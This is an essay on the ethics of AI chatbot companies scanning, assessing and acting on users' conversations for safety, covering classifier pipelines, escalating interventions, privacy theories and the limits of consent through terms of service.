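# The ethics of monitoring and evaluating the users of AI systems for safety

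## How AI services monitor, assess and act on their users

Companies that run AI chatbots examine what people type into them, partly to find signs that someone is in danger or is planning to hurt somebody else. If a company finds such signs, it may soften the chatbot's answer, show a helpline number, close the account or call the police. Doctors, schools and employers have long had to decide when they may monitor people for their own good or for the safety of others, and whether they must tell them. Chatbots raise the same questions on an enormous scale, and in conversations that many users take to be private. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*), and people often treat it as a therapist, a professional assistant or a friend.

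### Monitoring, assessing and intervening

Safety monitoring means examining what users write, using software or human reviewers, to find risks of harm. An assessment is a judgement that a user is in distress, dangerous, under age or misusing the service. An intervention is anything the company does because of that judgement.

Monitoring users, assessing them and acting on them can each happen without the others, though public argument often groups them together as "surveillance". Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has a tool that monitors how people use the product by grouping conversations into broad topics, without assessing any individual. A reviewer can assess a user, conclude that nothing is wrong and do nothing. A company can also change its chatbot's answers without assessing anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give every user less detail about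 past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Such a rule spares users from suspicion, but it gives a historian of terrorism the same limited answers as everyone else.

In an invented case that will help to test the arguments, a novelist is writing a book whose main character takes her own life. For six weeks, mostly after midnight, the novelist asks a chatbot about this character: what she would think about in her last days, what she would write to her sister, whether her friends would notice that she had grown calm. Some of the messages are in the first person because the chapters are. The novelist mentioned the book once, in the first week. She is well and absorbed in her work. But a user in real danger could send the same messages, including the mention of a novel, since people sometimes use fiction to say what they cannot say outright.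 Any conclusion that a program or a reviewer draws from the text alone therefore has to apply to both users.

Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, over active conversations in the Claude app to look for talk of suicide and self-harm. The classifier is designed to flag both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide. When it flags either, the app shows a banner with sources of help. In its tests of Claude's replies, the company classes fiction as ambiguous because the user's intent is unclear.

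### From flag to appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with automated detection. Classifiers run alongside reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. Other tools compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal material or check them against blocklists. The systems analyse behaviour as well as content. OpenAI has also worked on ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that build up slowly, because a message that looks harmless by itself can look different as part of a pattern within one conversation or across several. Six weeks of the novelist's questions might therefore attract notice even if no single question did.

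Long conversations also seem harder for a model to handle well. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer, multi-turn scenarios. (The longer scenarios varied in severity, so length may not explain the whole gap.)

When the automated systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained employee or contractor reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and considers any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human review because software can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a rule violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, or pass the case on for more detailed review.

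The protection this gives depends on how much time the reviewers have. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A reviewer with time to read only the novelist's latest exchange would miss the one earlier mention of her book.

If the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once. It may disable the account, close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. When the risk is self-harm, ChatGPT instead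 points the user to crisis services and, in the most serious cases, to emergency help, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents. By this published description, a conversation like the novelist's would not lead to a police report, because she threatens nobody.

The last stage is the appeal. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, its page on content moderation, says only that the company "may" notify users of a decision and the reasons for it. Users who are not told the reasons will find it hard to contest the decision.

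Anthropic receives far fewer appeals than it issues bans. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, or roughly one appeal for every 29 bans and about one reversal for every nine or ten appeals. These figures cannot show how often judgements about danger were wrong, because they cover every kind of ban, including bans on people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

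Anthropic's own pipeline focuses more on acting during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each checking for a different kind of harm. When one detects a likely violation, the service can steer the next reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text Claude receives before the user's messages. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. For some risks, such as hacking, Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose misuse that no single exchange would reveal. Staff have separate procedures for concerns raised from outside, such as a report from another user. Anthropic bases these procedures on evidence about how to judge whether a suicide risk is specific and imminent.

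The 2025 description does not include a stage for reporting users to the police, but Anthropic has reported a user. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) says that deputies arrested a Florida woman after the company passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

OpenAI has also moved towards faster, automatic action. Under changes it announced in October 2026, ChatGPT can end a chat when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Acting before a human has read the exchange saves time in urgent cases, but it also means that the classifier's mistakes affect users before anyone has reviewed them.

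### Interventions in order of intrusiveness

The measures range from some that a user may never notice to one that can result in officers visiting her home. They are listed below in order of how much they take away from the user and how many other people learn about her.

1. A changed answer. The model leaves out details or takes a more careful tone, sometimes because the service has added a hidden instruction. The user sees only the result.
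2. A helpline notice. In Claude, Anthropic offers crisis lines by phone, text or chat, and a short safety plan that users can draw up for themselves. The conversation continues.
3. A switched model, also known as safety routing. The service passes a message to a different model because a classifier marked it as sensitive. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* quotes an OpenAI announcement of October 2025 that sensitive parts of conversations would go to its GPT-5 Instant model, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.
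4. A refusal. ChatGPT's training teaches it to decline requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm. Ending the whole chat is a stronger form of the same thing.
5. An identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and stores. Age checks are a variant. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes disabling accounts that show signs of a user under 18 and restoring them if the user passes a check, whereas OpenAI moves suspected minors to a teenage version of ChatGPT and lets misplaced adults prove their age.
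6. A ban. A warning or a temporary pause may come first.
7. A notice to a relative or friend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out an optional feature through which adults name someone whom the company may alert if they seem at serious risk of harming themselves. The alert contains no chat text, and ChatGPT first tells the user that it may go out.
8. A report to the police, or referral. OpenAI made more than 200 of these in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin reported.

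Reasonable people could rank some of these measures differently. A writer who keeps years of drafts in her account might well prefer a brief message to a friend she chose over a ban. Ranking is also harder because users may not notice the milder measures. A changed answer does the user little harm, but she cannot object to it if she does not know about it, whereas she can see a ban and appeal against it, severe as it is. The more severe measures also get more human review. At OpenAI, a trained reviewer checks every alert to a trusted contact before it is sent, but nobody could check every softened reply in advance, so the mildest measures depend most on the classifier being right.

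Some of the escalating measures that AI services apply to users also serve purposes unrelated to danger. Anthropic, for example, may ask for identification as part of a routine check or when someone tries to use certain capabilities, without needing to judge that person first.

### Four purposes

A company can have four reasons for examining conversations and acting on them: to protect the user, protect other people, protect itself, and improve the product. The reason determines what the company would have to show to justify the measure.

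The strongest reason to override a user's wishes is to protect other people. If a user is about to attack a school, his objection to a police report is not decisive, because he has no right to waive other people's safety. The company still has to show that the danger is real and that the report is likely to help.

When the aim is to protect the user herself, her objection carries far more weight because the life in question is hers. The company must explain why its view of what is good for her should override her own. It might argue that a person in acute crisis is not choosing freely. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the user in danger, but it doesn't apply to the novelist.

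Much of the routine work of monitoring users protects the company. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for banning people, along with repeated violations of its usage policy. There may be good commercial or legal reasons for the location rule, but a company should not defend it as urgently as it would a measure to save lives.

Improving the product is an even weaker reason to read users' conversations without their agreement, since nobody comes to immediate harm if they refuse. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that sensitive details get through. Someone who works with the conversations doubted that users knew that people were reading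 them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Companies can do such work with users' participation. For one set of tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic used conversations that people had chosen to share through a feedback button.

Most measures serve several purposes at once, which makes it hard to know which justification to examine. A helpline notice may save a life, but it may also help the company in court, and OpenAI already faces lawsuits that blame an earlier model in part for several suicides. Mixed motives do not make the notice wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether the company would design it the same way if only the user's interests counted, and whether the company later uses the text it scanned for the user's safety in unrelated work.

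### Autonomy and dignity

Autonomy is a person's capacity to run her life according to her own reasons and values. Other people can undermine it by blocking her choices, deceiving her, or withholding information she needs to choose well. Harm to individual autonomy is one of five kinds of harm that Anthropic weighs when writing its policies, alongside physical, psychological, economic and societal harm.

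Dignity is the standing every person has as someone who matters in her own right, however useful or troublesome she is. Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea, held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. Respecting someone's dignity involves listening to her and giving her reasons, rather than treating her as a case or a source of data.

A measure can violate one of these and barely affect the other. If the service gives the novelist less detailed answers without telling her, she may conclude that the chatbot has nothing better to offer and cut the chapter. She has then made a decision about her own book based on a false belief that the company allowed her to form, though nobody has insulted her. If a contractor instead reads the same chapter, with her name removed, to grade the chatbot's replies, none of her choices change. Her complaint,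 if she has one, is that strangers used her unfinished work as raw material without asking.

A helpline banner is harder to classify. It blocks nothing and she can ignore it, but she may still resent the suggestion that she is unwell, especially if it appears every night for six weeks. Yet respect for the other user, who sends the same messages and means them, may require showing the banner.

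## Privacy and the scanning of conversations

A classifier has to process the novelist's messages before Claude can show her a helpline banner. It also processes everyone else's messages, although most of those people are in no danger. Whether this reduces their privacy depends on what privacy is, and philosophers have given three main answers.

### Access, control and context

On the access account, a person has privacy to the extent that others do not observe her or know things about her. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) divides access into two kinds. Weak access means that someone or something acquires the information, as a security camera does. Strong access requires an observer who perceives or understands it. The novelist loses some privacy in the strong sense when a reviewer reads her chapter, even if she is happy for him to read it.

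On the control account, privacy is a person's power to decide who gets information about her and what they do with it. A woman who tells a friend a secret keeps her privacy in this sense because she chose the friend, but she loses it when she can no longer decide where the secret goes. The novelist therefore loses some privacy as soon as she sends a message that the company can store, scan or reuse without asking her. Defenders of this account usually connect control with autonomy and with the freedom to present oneself differently to a sister, an employer and a doctor.

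The third account is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum developed. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Each norm specifies whose information it is, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and the rule under which it may pass. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. A new flow that breaks an existing norm may still be acceptable, so Nissenbaum next considers whether it serves the purpose of the setting (here, the patient's health) and the interests of the individual and of society.

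This account is hard to apply to chatbots because they don't belong to one fixed setting. The novelist uses hers as an editor, while another user confides in it as he would in a therapist. Therapists keep confidences except in cases of serious danger, so the norms of therapy would allow some safety review, but they would not allow strangers to read the conversation to improve a commercial product. The norms for a private notebook would rule out both kinds of reading.

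Contextual integrity can also explain a difference that the access account does not capture. A safety reviewer and a contractor who grades the chatbot's answers may read the same page, and on the access account the novelist then loses the same amount of privacy to each. But they read it for different purposes, and many people would accept the reviewer and object to the contractor.

A person can lose privacy without being wronged. Hernández (2025) distinguishes how much privacy people have from their right to it. A paramedic who searches an unconscious man's wallet for an allergy card reduces his privacy, but few people would say that she violates his rights. Scanning conversations could likewise reduce users' privacy and still be justified.

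### The argument that scanning takes nothing

Organisations that scan messages have often defended themselves with a short argument:

1. People lose privacy only when a person gains access to their information.
2. A classifier is not a person.
3. So users lose nothing before a human looks.

The argument that software can scan messages without invading privacy is much older than chatbots. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* traces it to 1995, when US prosecutors investigating hackers used it to defend having software inspect email on Harvard University's network. Google later made the same argument about Gmail, as did the National Security Agency in 2013 when it was criticized for mass surveillance.

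Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, give the argument a philosophical basis. They think people want privacy mainly because they care how others see them. We reveal different things to different people and learn about ourselves from their reactions. If a man who wants to seem witty makes a joke and nobody laughs, he may conclude that he is less witty than he thought. This depends on an audience that can form an opinion. Elliott and Soifer compare an AI system to a neighbour's cat, which can watch you all day without threatening your privacy as its owner would, since only the owner can attach meaning to what she sees.

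Some users also see a machine reading their words as very different from a human reading them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. One woman felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person".

Control theorists would reject the first premise, since a user can lose control of her words without anyone reading them. Elliott and Soifer reply that a lack of control is not the same as a lack of privacy. They have a point. If a woman leaves her diary on a train and the finder returns it unopened, her secrets are still secret. But she would have a complaint against someone who took the diary on purpose, even if he never opened it, though we can argue about whether the complaint is about privacy.

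Data protection law can apply to scanning even when no human reads the conversation. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* points out that the law does not distinguish between machine and human access, because it assumes that a human is ultimately in charge of any processing.

The second premise is literally true, but it may not help the company. The Nation's article proposes that courts treat programs as legal agents of whoever deploys them, much as they treat employees. A company could then not deny knowing what its software had learned. On this view, a program knows something if it can use the information, just as a burglar shows that he knows a safe's combination by opening the safe. Chopra and White, in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, likewise think it irrelevant that only a program had access, because they focus on what the program can do and what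 its owner has empowered it to do.

*Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* (Chopra, 2014) discusses one reader's reply to this line of thought, which is that a police dog could sniff around his house and give an alert without bothering him much, so long as no officer was there to interpret it. In a safety pipeline, someone usually does interpret the alert, because the classifier picks out conversations for a human to read, and these are the ones that users would least like a stranger to see. In other cases the software acts without a human, and ChatGPT can now end a conversation about violence before anyone has read it.

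The comparison with a cat also fits current AI systems poorly. Elliott and Soifer published it in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had in mind systems that build profiles from large amounts of data. Claude, which also powers Anthropic's classifiers, can summarise the novelist's chapter, explain why the letter to the sister matters, and judge whether the character's calm is a warning sign. Register and colleagues think AI systems may soon be capable of strong access if it requires only understanding, and that this is less likely but still possible if it requires conscious experience.

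I would not put much weight on the answer. On the first view, there is a good case that language models are readers, and the second view leaves out much of what users worry about. An unconscious program can still cause the novelist to lose her account, even though it will not think less of her or gossip about her.

Elliott and Soifer accept this last point. They distinguish privacy interests from what they call security interests, which are interests in not being harmed by the use of one's information. An algorithm can deny someone a mortgage without any person forming an opinion of him. So even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises show at most that users lose no privacy before a human looks, and users may still lose a good answer, an account or a conversation that was helping them.

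The argument is right that a company looking for signs of danger exposes its users to fewer strangers if software screens most conversations than if staff read them at random. Register and colleagues see a possible benefit in AI therapy that no person observes, for people too ashamed to speak to a human. But this benefit disappears if a flagged conversation goes to a human reader, and the people with the most to confide are the most likely to be flagged.

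### Inferences the user never stated

A classifier creates new information about users. When it marks the novelist as a possible suicide risk, it records something about her that she never disclosed and that is false. Someone who doesn't mind a system storing her words may still object to the conclusions it draws from them.

ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves short notes about a person for use in later conversations, gives some idea of what a commercial chatbot records about its users. It is meant for convenience rather than safety, but users can inspect and export the notes, which they usually can't do with a safety classifier's output. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people who had requested their ChatGPT data under European data protection law and donated it for research. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.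 The data contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80.

Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request that the researchers could detect. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but the imbalance is too large for missed requests to explain much of it. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save details without being asked if they might be useful later. OpenAI also tells users that ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information unless asked.

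About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Just over half (52%) described something about the user's mind, such as a wish, a plan, an emotion or a belief. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another recorded a fear of failure over career decisions.

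These percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, did most of the labelling. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model 74% of the time on personal data and about 93% on psychological content. The participants were also regular users with at least 100 conversations each, so a casual user would probably have less on file.

GPT-4o compared the entries with each user's full history and judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased the user's own words, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% were weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Some entries went only slightly beyond what the user wrote. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

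The study gives little support to the fear that chatbots mostly invent things about people. It does show how a passing remark can become a lasting record. Someone who mentions being lonely one evening may feel better by the weekend, but the note remains until somebody changes or deletes it. Fiction can enter the record too. One user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting job, and it saved the new occupation as a memory. The novelist's record could easily include similar entries.

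Other systems go further and look for motives. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built one that reads chat logs or records of computer use, groups observations that seem unrelated, and repeatedly draws more general conclusions about why the person behaves as she does. The researchers want the system to be able to infer, for example, that a student prefers a particular writing program because it makes her feel like a serious academic, and not just note that she uses it. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the system's conclusions an average of 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an earlier method. For accuracy, the system averaged 1.30, a little below the earlier method's 1.72.

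Zhao and colleagues want to make AI assistants more helpful, and hope to tell people things they had not noticed about themselves. A safety team could use the same technique to look for despair in months of harmless messages. The novelist could not then protect herself by choosing her words carefully, because no single message would have given her away.

Such inferences may not wrong anyone. Mainz argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever he likes from it without violating a right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith does not realise that this reveals his kidney failure, which he would rather Tom did not know about, but Tom works it out. Tom obtained each fact properly and then only thought about them, so it is hard to say when he did anything wrong. Mainz thinks the same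 holds when a computer makes the inference. If a man tells a neighbour about his pickup truck, the neighbour may use public data to calculate that the man probably votes Republican.

Mainz's principle seems right about Tom, but companies will find it harder to rely on. It applies only to information they obtained legitimately, and it doesn't specify what counts as legitimate. The novelist submitted her chapter to get help with it, and she may not have agreed to a psychological assessment. Mainz also allows that if Tom had asked about the dialysis knowing what it would reveal, and that Smith did not know, we might say that he had deceived Smith, and the principle would no longer apply. AI companies know far more than their users about what a model can infer from ordinary text, so they are often closer to Tom in this second case.

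A further objection comes from contextual integrity. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read minds. Her patients came to her willingly, but they expected to choose what to tell her, and her ability removes that choice. A chatbot that infers depression from word choice and the time of night does something similar on a smaller scale. Under Nissenbaum's method, the next question is whether the inference serves the person's purpose in coming. It might well do so for a user in danger, but probably not for someone who wanted help with a chapter.

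### The power to look

Even if no one ever reads the novelist's conversations, staff could open the six weeks of drafts in her account whenever the company's rules allowed, and the company can rewrite those rules. Some philosophers think this power is already a harm. Philip Pettit, the best-known recent defender of the republican theory of freedom, holds that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. On this view, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because she depends on his staying kind.

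On this view, a company's access to chats is worrying mainly when no one outside the company can limit it or find out about it. The company is like a landlord who keeps a key to a tenant's flat. The tenant has little to fear from the key if the landlord must give a day's notice before he enters and she can take him to court if he doesn't. But if he can come in whenever he likes without telling her, she will live differently, perhaps without noticing.

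A company that holds its users' conversations has a power like that of banks, which could look through our spending, and phone companies, which could listen to our calls. We accept those powers partly because laws restrict them, so the comparison supports the demand for checks. The power comes from storing the conversations and would exist without any safety scanning, but scanning makes it much easier to use. A classifier can search every user's conversations every day for people who sound desperate or angry, which nobody could do by hand, and the company can change what it looks for.

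Parties other than the company may also gain access to users' conversations. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes a legal order that required it to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely during a lawsuit brought by the newspaper. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but the Times continued to demand a set of user data dating from April to September of that year. These users had no part in the dispute. Even if a company assures users that only software reads their conversations today, other people may read them later, so deleting the conversations is the most dependable protection.

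Users seem to understand this. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) identified nine kinds of privacy and security control by examining 87 chatbot apps. They then surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant rated four of the controls in an imagined conversation about anxiety, low mood or a relationship problem.

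Being able to delete conversations increased people's willingness to confide more than almost anything else. Compared with deletion, the odds of a higher rating were about 75% lower for a control that keeps processing on the user's own device and 69% lower for the option to keep conversations out of model training. These figures do not mean that the two controls made people less willing to confide than having no control would. Many participants did not understand on-device processing, and one thought it was a speed setting.

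Of the nine controls, the option to refuse model training also made people feel the least protected. It seems to have raised a possibility that many had not considered. Another 59 participants, about one in six, thought that no control would give them meaningful protection. One person had a fear specific to safety monitoring, that being too honest about one's struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house".

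### People who read the chats

The argument about machine scanning no longer holds once a person reads the chats, and people do read them, often for reasons unrelated to safety. The contractors Cox described can see whole conversations, and part of their work is to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. These aims are worthwhile and may make the product safer.

Elliott and Soifer offer an analogy that supports hiding usernames from the contractors, as OpenAI does. A woman who has to cross a public place with only a small towel might do best to wrap it around her head, because people will then see her body without knowing that it is hers.

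*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. OpenAI warns on its page for Privacy Filter, the model that removes personal details, that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A novelist's name might be removed while the plot of her book, her town and her sister's illness stayed in. Most contractors would not recognise her from these details, but a friend would. Removing names also doesn't help a writer who wants to decide for herself when a draft is ready for readers, a choice that would be protected if privacy means control over one's information.

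The practice extends beyond OpenAI. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that workers reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots came across personal details. Constantin adds that Anthropic uses human review only for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked where it tells users that humans may read their conversations, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared.

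In Europe, removing names may not end an organisation's legal duties either. According to Constantin, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient could not identify them. The ruling fits the control account better than the access account, because the duty arises before anyone else has looked at the data.

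### Analysis in aggregate

Companies can also learn from conversations without anyone reading them one by one. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, its tool for grouping conversations by topic. A language model extracts a few features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system then drops groups that are too small and checks the summaries for anything that might identify a person. An analyst might learn that many people want help with novels about grief without seeing any text from those novels.

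The approach soon became a normal way to study chatbots. Anthropic used it in 2025 for reports on how people use Claude at work and for a study of conversations in which people sought emotional support. The same year, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use in which automated classifiers labelled the messages so researchers did not have to read them.

On the access account, the novelist loses almost no privacy to a tool like Clio. She has no more control than before, but the flow of information resembles a hospital counting its diagnoses, which few patients mind. I think this is the easiest kind of monitoring to defend, as long as the results stay general. However, Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, and then removed them. That was reasonable, but it shows that a company can trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. Users then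 depend on the rules about who may do this and why.

General findings can also affect individuals, including those whose conversations were never analysed. If an analysis showed that people who write about death after midnight are more often in danger, the company might start treating everyone who does so with more caution. Register and colleagues note that AI models can reveal things about groups even when the data identify nobody, a problem that accounts of privacy centred on one person's information do not handle well.

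### Whether people hold back

Safety monitoring could leave people worse off if they hide their distress because they expect to be watched. Even a small effect would matter, because OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as Kwesi and colleagues note in their 2026 survey.

Older research on government surveillance suggests that people hold back when they think they may be watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013. Reading about terrorism was legal, so some of the people who stopped were probably avoiding suspicion. But looking up an encyclopedia article is very different from confiding in a chatbot, which replies warmly and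 is available in the middle of the night, so the finding may not apply to chatbot users.

In the research that Register and colleagues review, people tend to disclose more as they grow comfortable with a conversational system, and the effort of managing their privacy can wear them down until they stop trying. Others feel uneasy with such systems and say less. The same person may do both at different times.

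For their 2025 study, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in August and September 2024. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it. Ten participants withheld or disguised details, or took technical precautions. The other eleven did nothing to protect themselves. Of these, some trusted the company, some thought precautions were pointless, and seven knew that sharing might harm them but cared more about immediate relief.

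Many of them did not know what they were choosing. Seventeen had only a vague idea of what happened to their data, and thirteen had never read a privacy policy. Seven wrongly believed that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, or similar health rules covered their conversations. If people speak freely because they think the law protects them, their openness is poor evidence that they don't mind being monitored.

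The ten participants mostly worried about employers, insurers and other outsiders getting hold of their chats, and some worried about hackers, so it would be wrong to read their caution as a reaction to safety monitoring. Nine of them wanted chatbots to detect conversations about mental health automatically, so that the service could offer extra privacy at that moment. That detection requires software to examine what they write.

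Neither the interviews nor the 2026 survey compared people who knew that a safety team might read their messages with people who did not, so they do not show how much monitoring itself changes what people say. Survey respondents also answered questions about imagined conversations, and people in real distress may behave quite differently. A direct test would have to measure whether users who know about the monitoring disclose less and whether they are less likely to find help.

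One of the interviews suggests a drawback that such a test might miss. To protect her privacy, a participant in her late sixties or early seventies asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then talked about her own troubles as if they were the character's. A classifier would have had to distinguish her from someone writing a novel.

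## Consent to being monitored

AI companies can answer many privacy complaints by pointing out that users agreed to the monitoring. Consent can permit other people to do things that would otherwise be wrong. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". If the novelist really agreed to let a classifier search her drafts for signs of suicide risk, she has little reason to complain when a helpline banner appears.

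### What makes consent valid

The fullest account of consent comes from medicine. The Hippocratic Oath told doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and informed consent became the rule only in the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone who has the capacity to decide and is free to refuse. Being informed usually means that the doctor has disclosed what matters and the patient has understood it.

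Consent also covers only a particular act, described in a particular way. A man who lets a doctor touch him for a cancer examination has not agreed to be touched for any other reason.

A doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult without her valid consent, even to help her. This holds even if she agreed several times before changing her mind. The main exception is when other people are in severe danger.

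Scanning text is different from surgery, and even in medicine not everything requires consent. A doctor who notices a mole on a patient's cheek may look at it carefully without asking, but an intimate examination without consent is a serious wrong. A classifier scanning a message seems closer to looking at the mole. A stranger reading six weeks of a user's first-person writing about suicide is more like the intimate examination, so the company needs stronger grounds for saying that the user consented, or a better reason to proceed without consent.

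### Accepting the terms of service

A company that relies on its terms of service could argue as follows:

1. The company told the user that it may examine conversations for safety.
2. She accepted its terms.
3. She could have refused and gone elsewhere.
4. An adult who accepts after being told, and who could have refused, gives valid consent.
5. So she has consented to safety monitoring.

Under much of American privacy law, roughly speaking, organisations publish a notice, and the law treats people who keep using the service, or who don't opt out, as having agreed. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, is one of the best-known critics of this approach.

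Companies generally publish a notice, but few users read it. Solove describes an overwhelming consensus among researchers that people don't read privacy policies, could not possibly read them all, and don't understand the few they look at. Most of the chatbot users whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had never read one. Rewriting the notices does not help much, because a notice short enough to read is too vague to inform anyone. If the novelist read that the company reviews conversations for safety, she still would not learn that the classifier flags fiction about suicide as well as real despair.

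A defender of the argument can reply that the company owes users only a fair chance to understand. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if the person did not understand everything that should have been disclosed. If a doctor gives a clear explanation and the patient doesn't bother to listen, it is hard to blame the doctor for the patient's ignorance. A company might say the same about users who scroll past its terms.

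This is a good reply when there is one doctor and one explanation. But internet users receive such requests from thousands of organisations, so someone who doesn't study each one is hardly careless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor who learns that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should also make some effort to explain it again. AI companies have good reason to know that most users have not read the terms.

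The second premise, about acceptance, depends on what the user did. Solove thinks that failing to opt out is no sign of agreement. Clicking a button is better evidence, but the novelist clicked it to get help with a book. She may have accepted "automated processing" without accepting an assessment of her state of mind. Companies also change their practices after users agree. Someone who joined ChatGPT in 2023 accepted its terms three years before OpenAI announced that it would end chats in which the user fixates on violence.

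The novelist could have written her book without a commercial chatbot, by hiring an editor or running a freely available model on her own computer. Refusing is much harder for someone who confides in a chatbot because he can't afford a therapist. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude would not help him avoid monitoring, since OpenAI and Anthropic both run safety classifiers. Neither user can use the chatbot but decline the monitoring. Consent can still be valid when one side sets the terms, as when airline passengers accept terms they can't negotiate, but clicking "agree" is then weaker evidence that the user wanted to be monitored.

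Some users may not be competent to consent to monitoring. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2020) explains that the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, and a similar presumption is reasonable for the novelist. But safety monitoring is partly meant to find teenagers who lied about their age and people who open an account during a crisis. The company's argument is weakest for these users, although they are the ones it most wants to protect.

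Accepting the terms therefore shows that a user had some opportunity to learn about the monitoring. It falls well short of the medical standard.

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that consent to the use of personal data is often not meaningful, but that paternalistic rules, the most obvious remedy, deny people's freedom even more directly. Asking for permission more often does not help, because people tire of the requests and stop thinking about them. Solove also objected to weighing privacy one person at a time. Each user might sensibly accept a small risk in return for a useful chatbot, but together they give the company a searchable archive of private distress that none of them chose to create.

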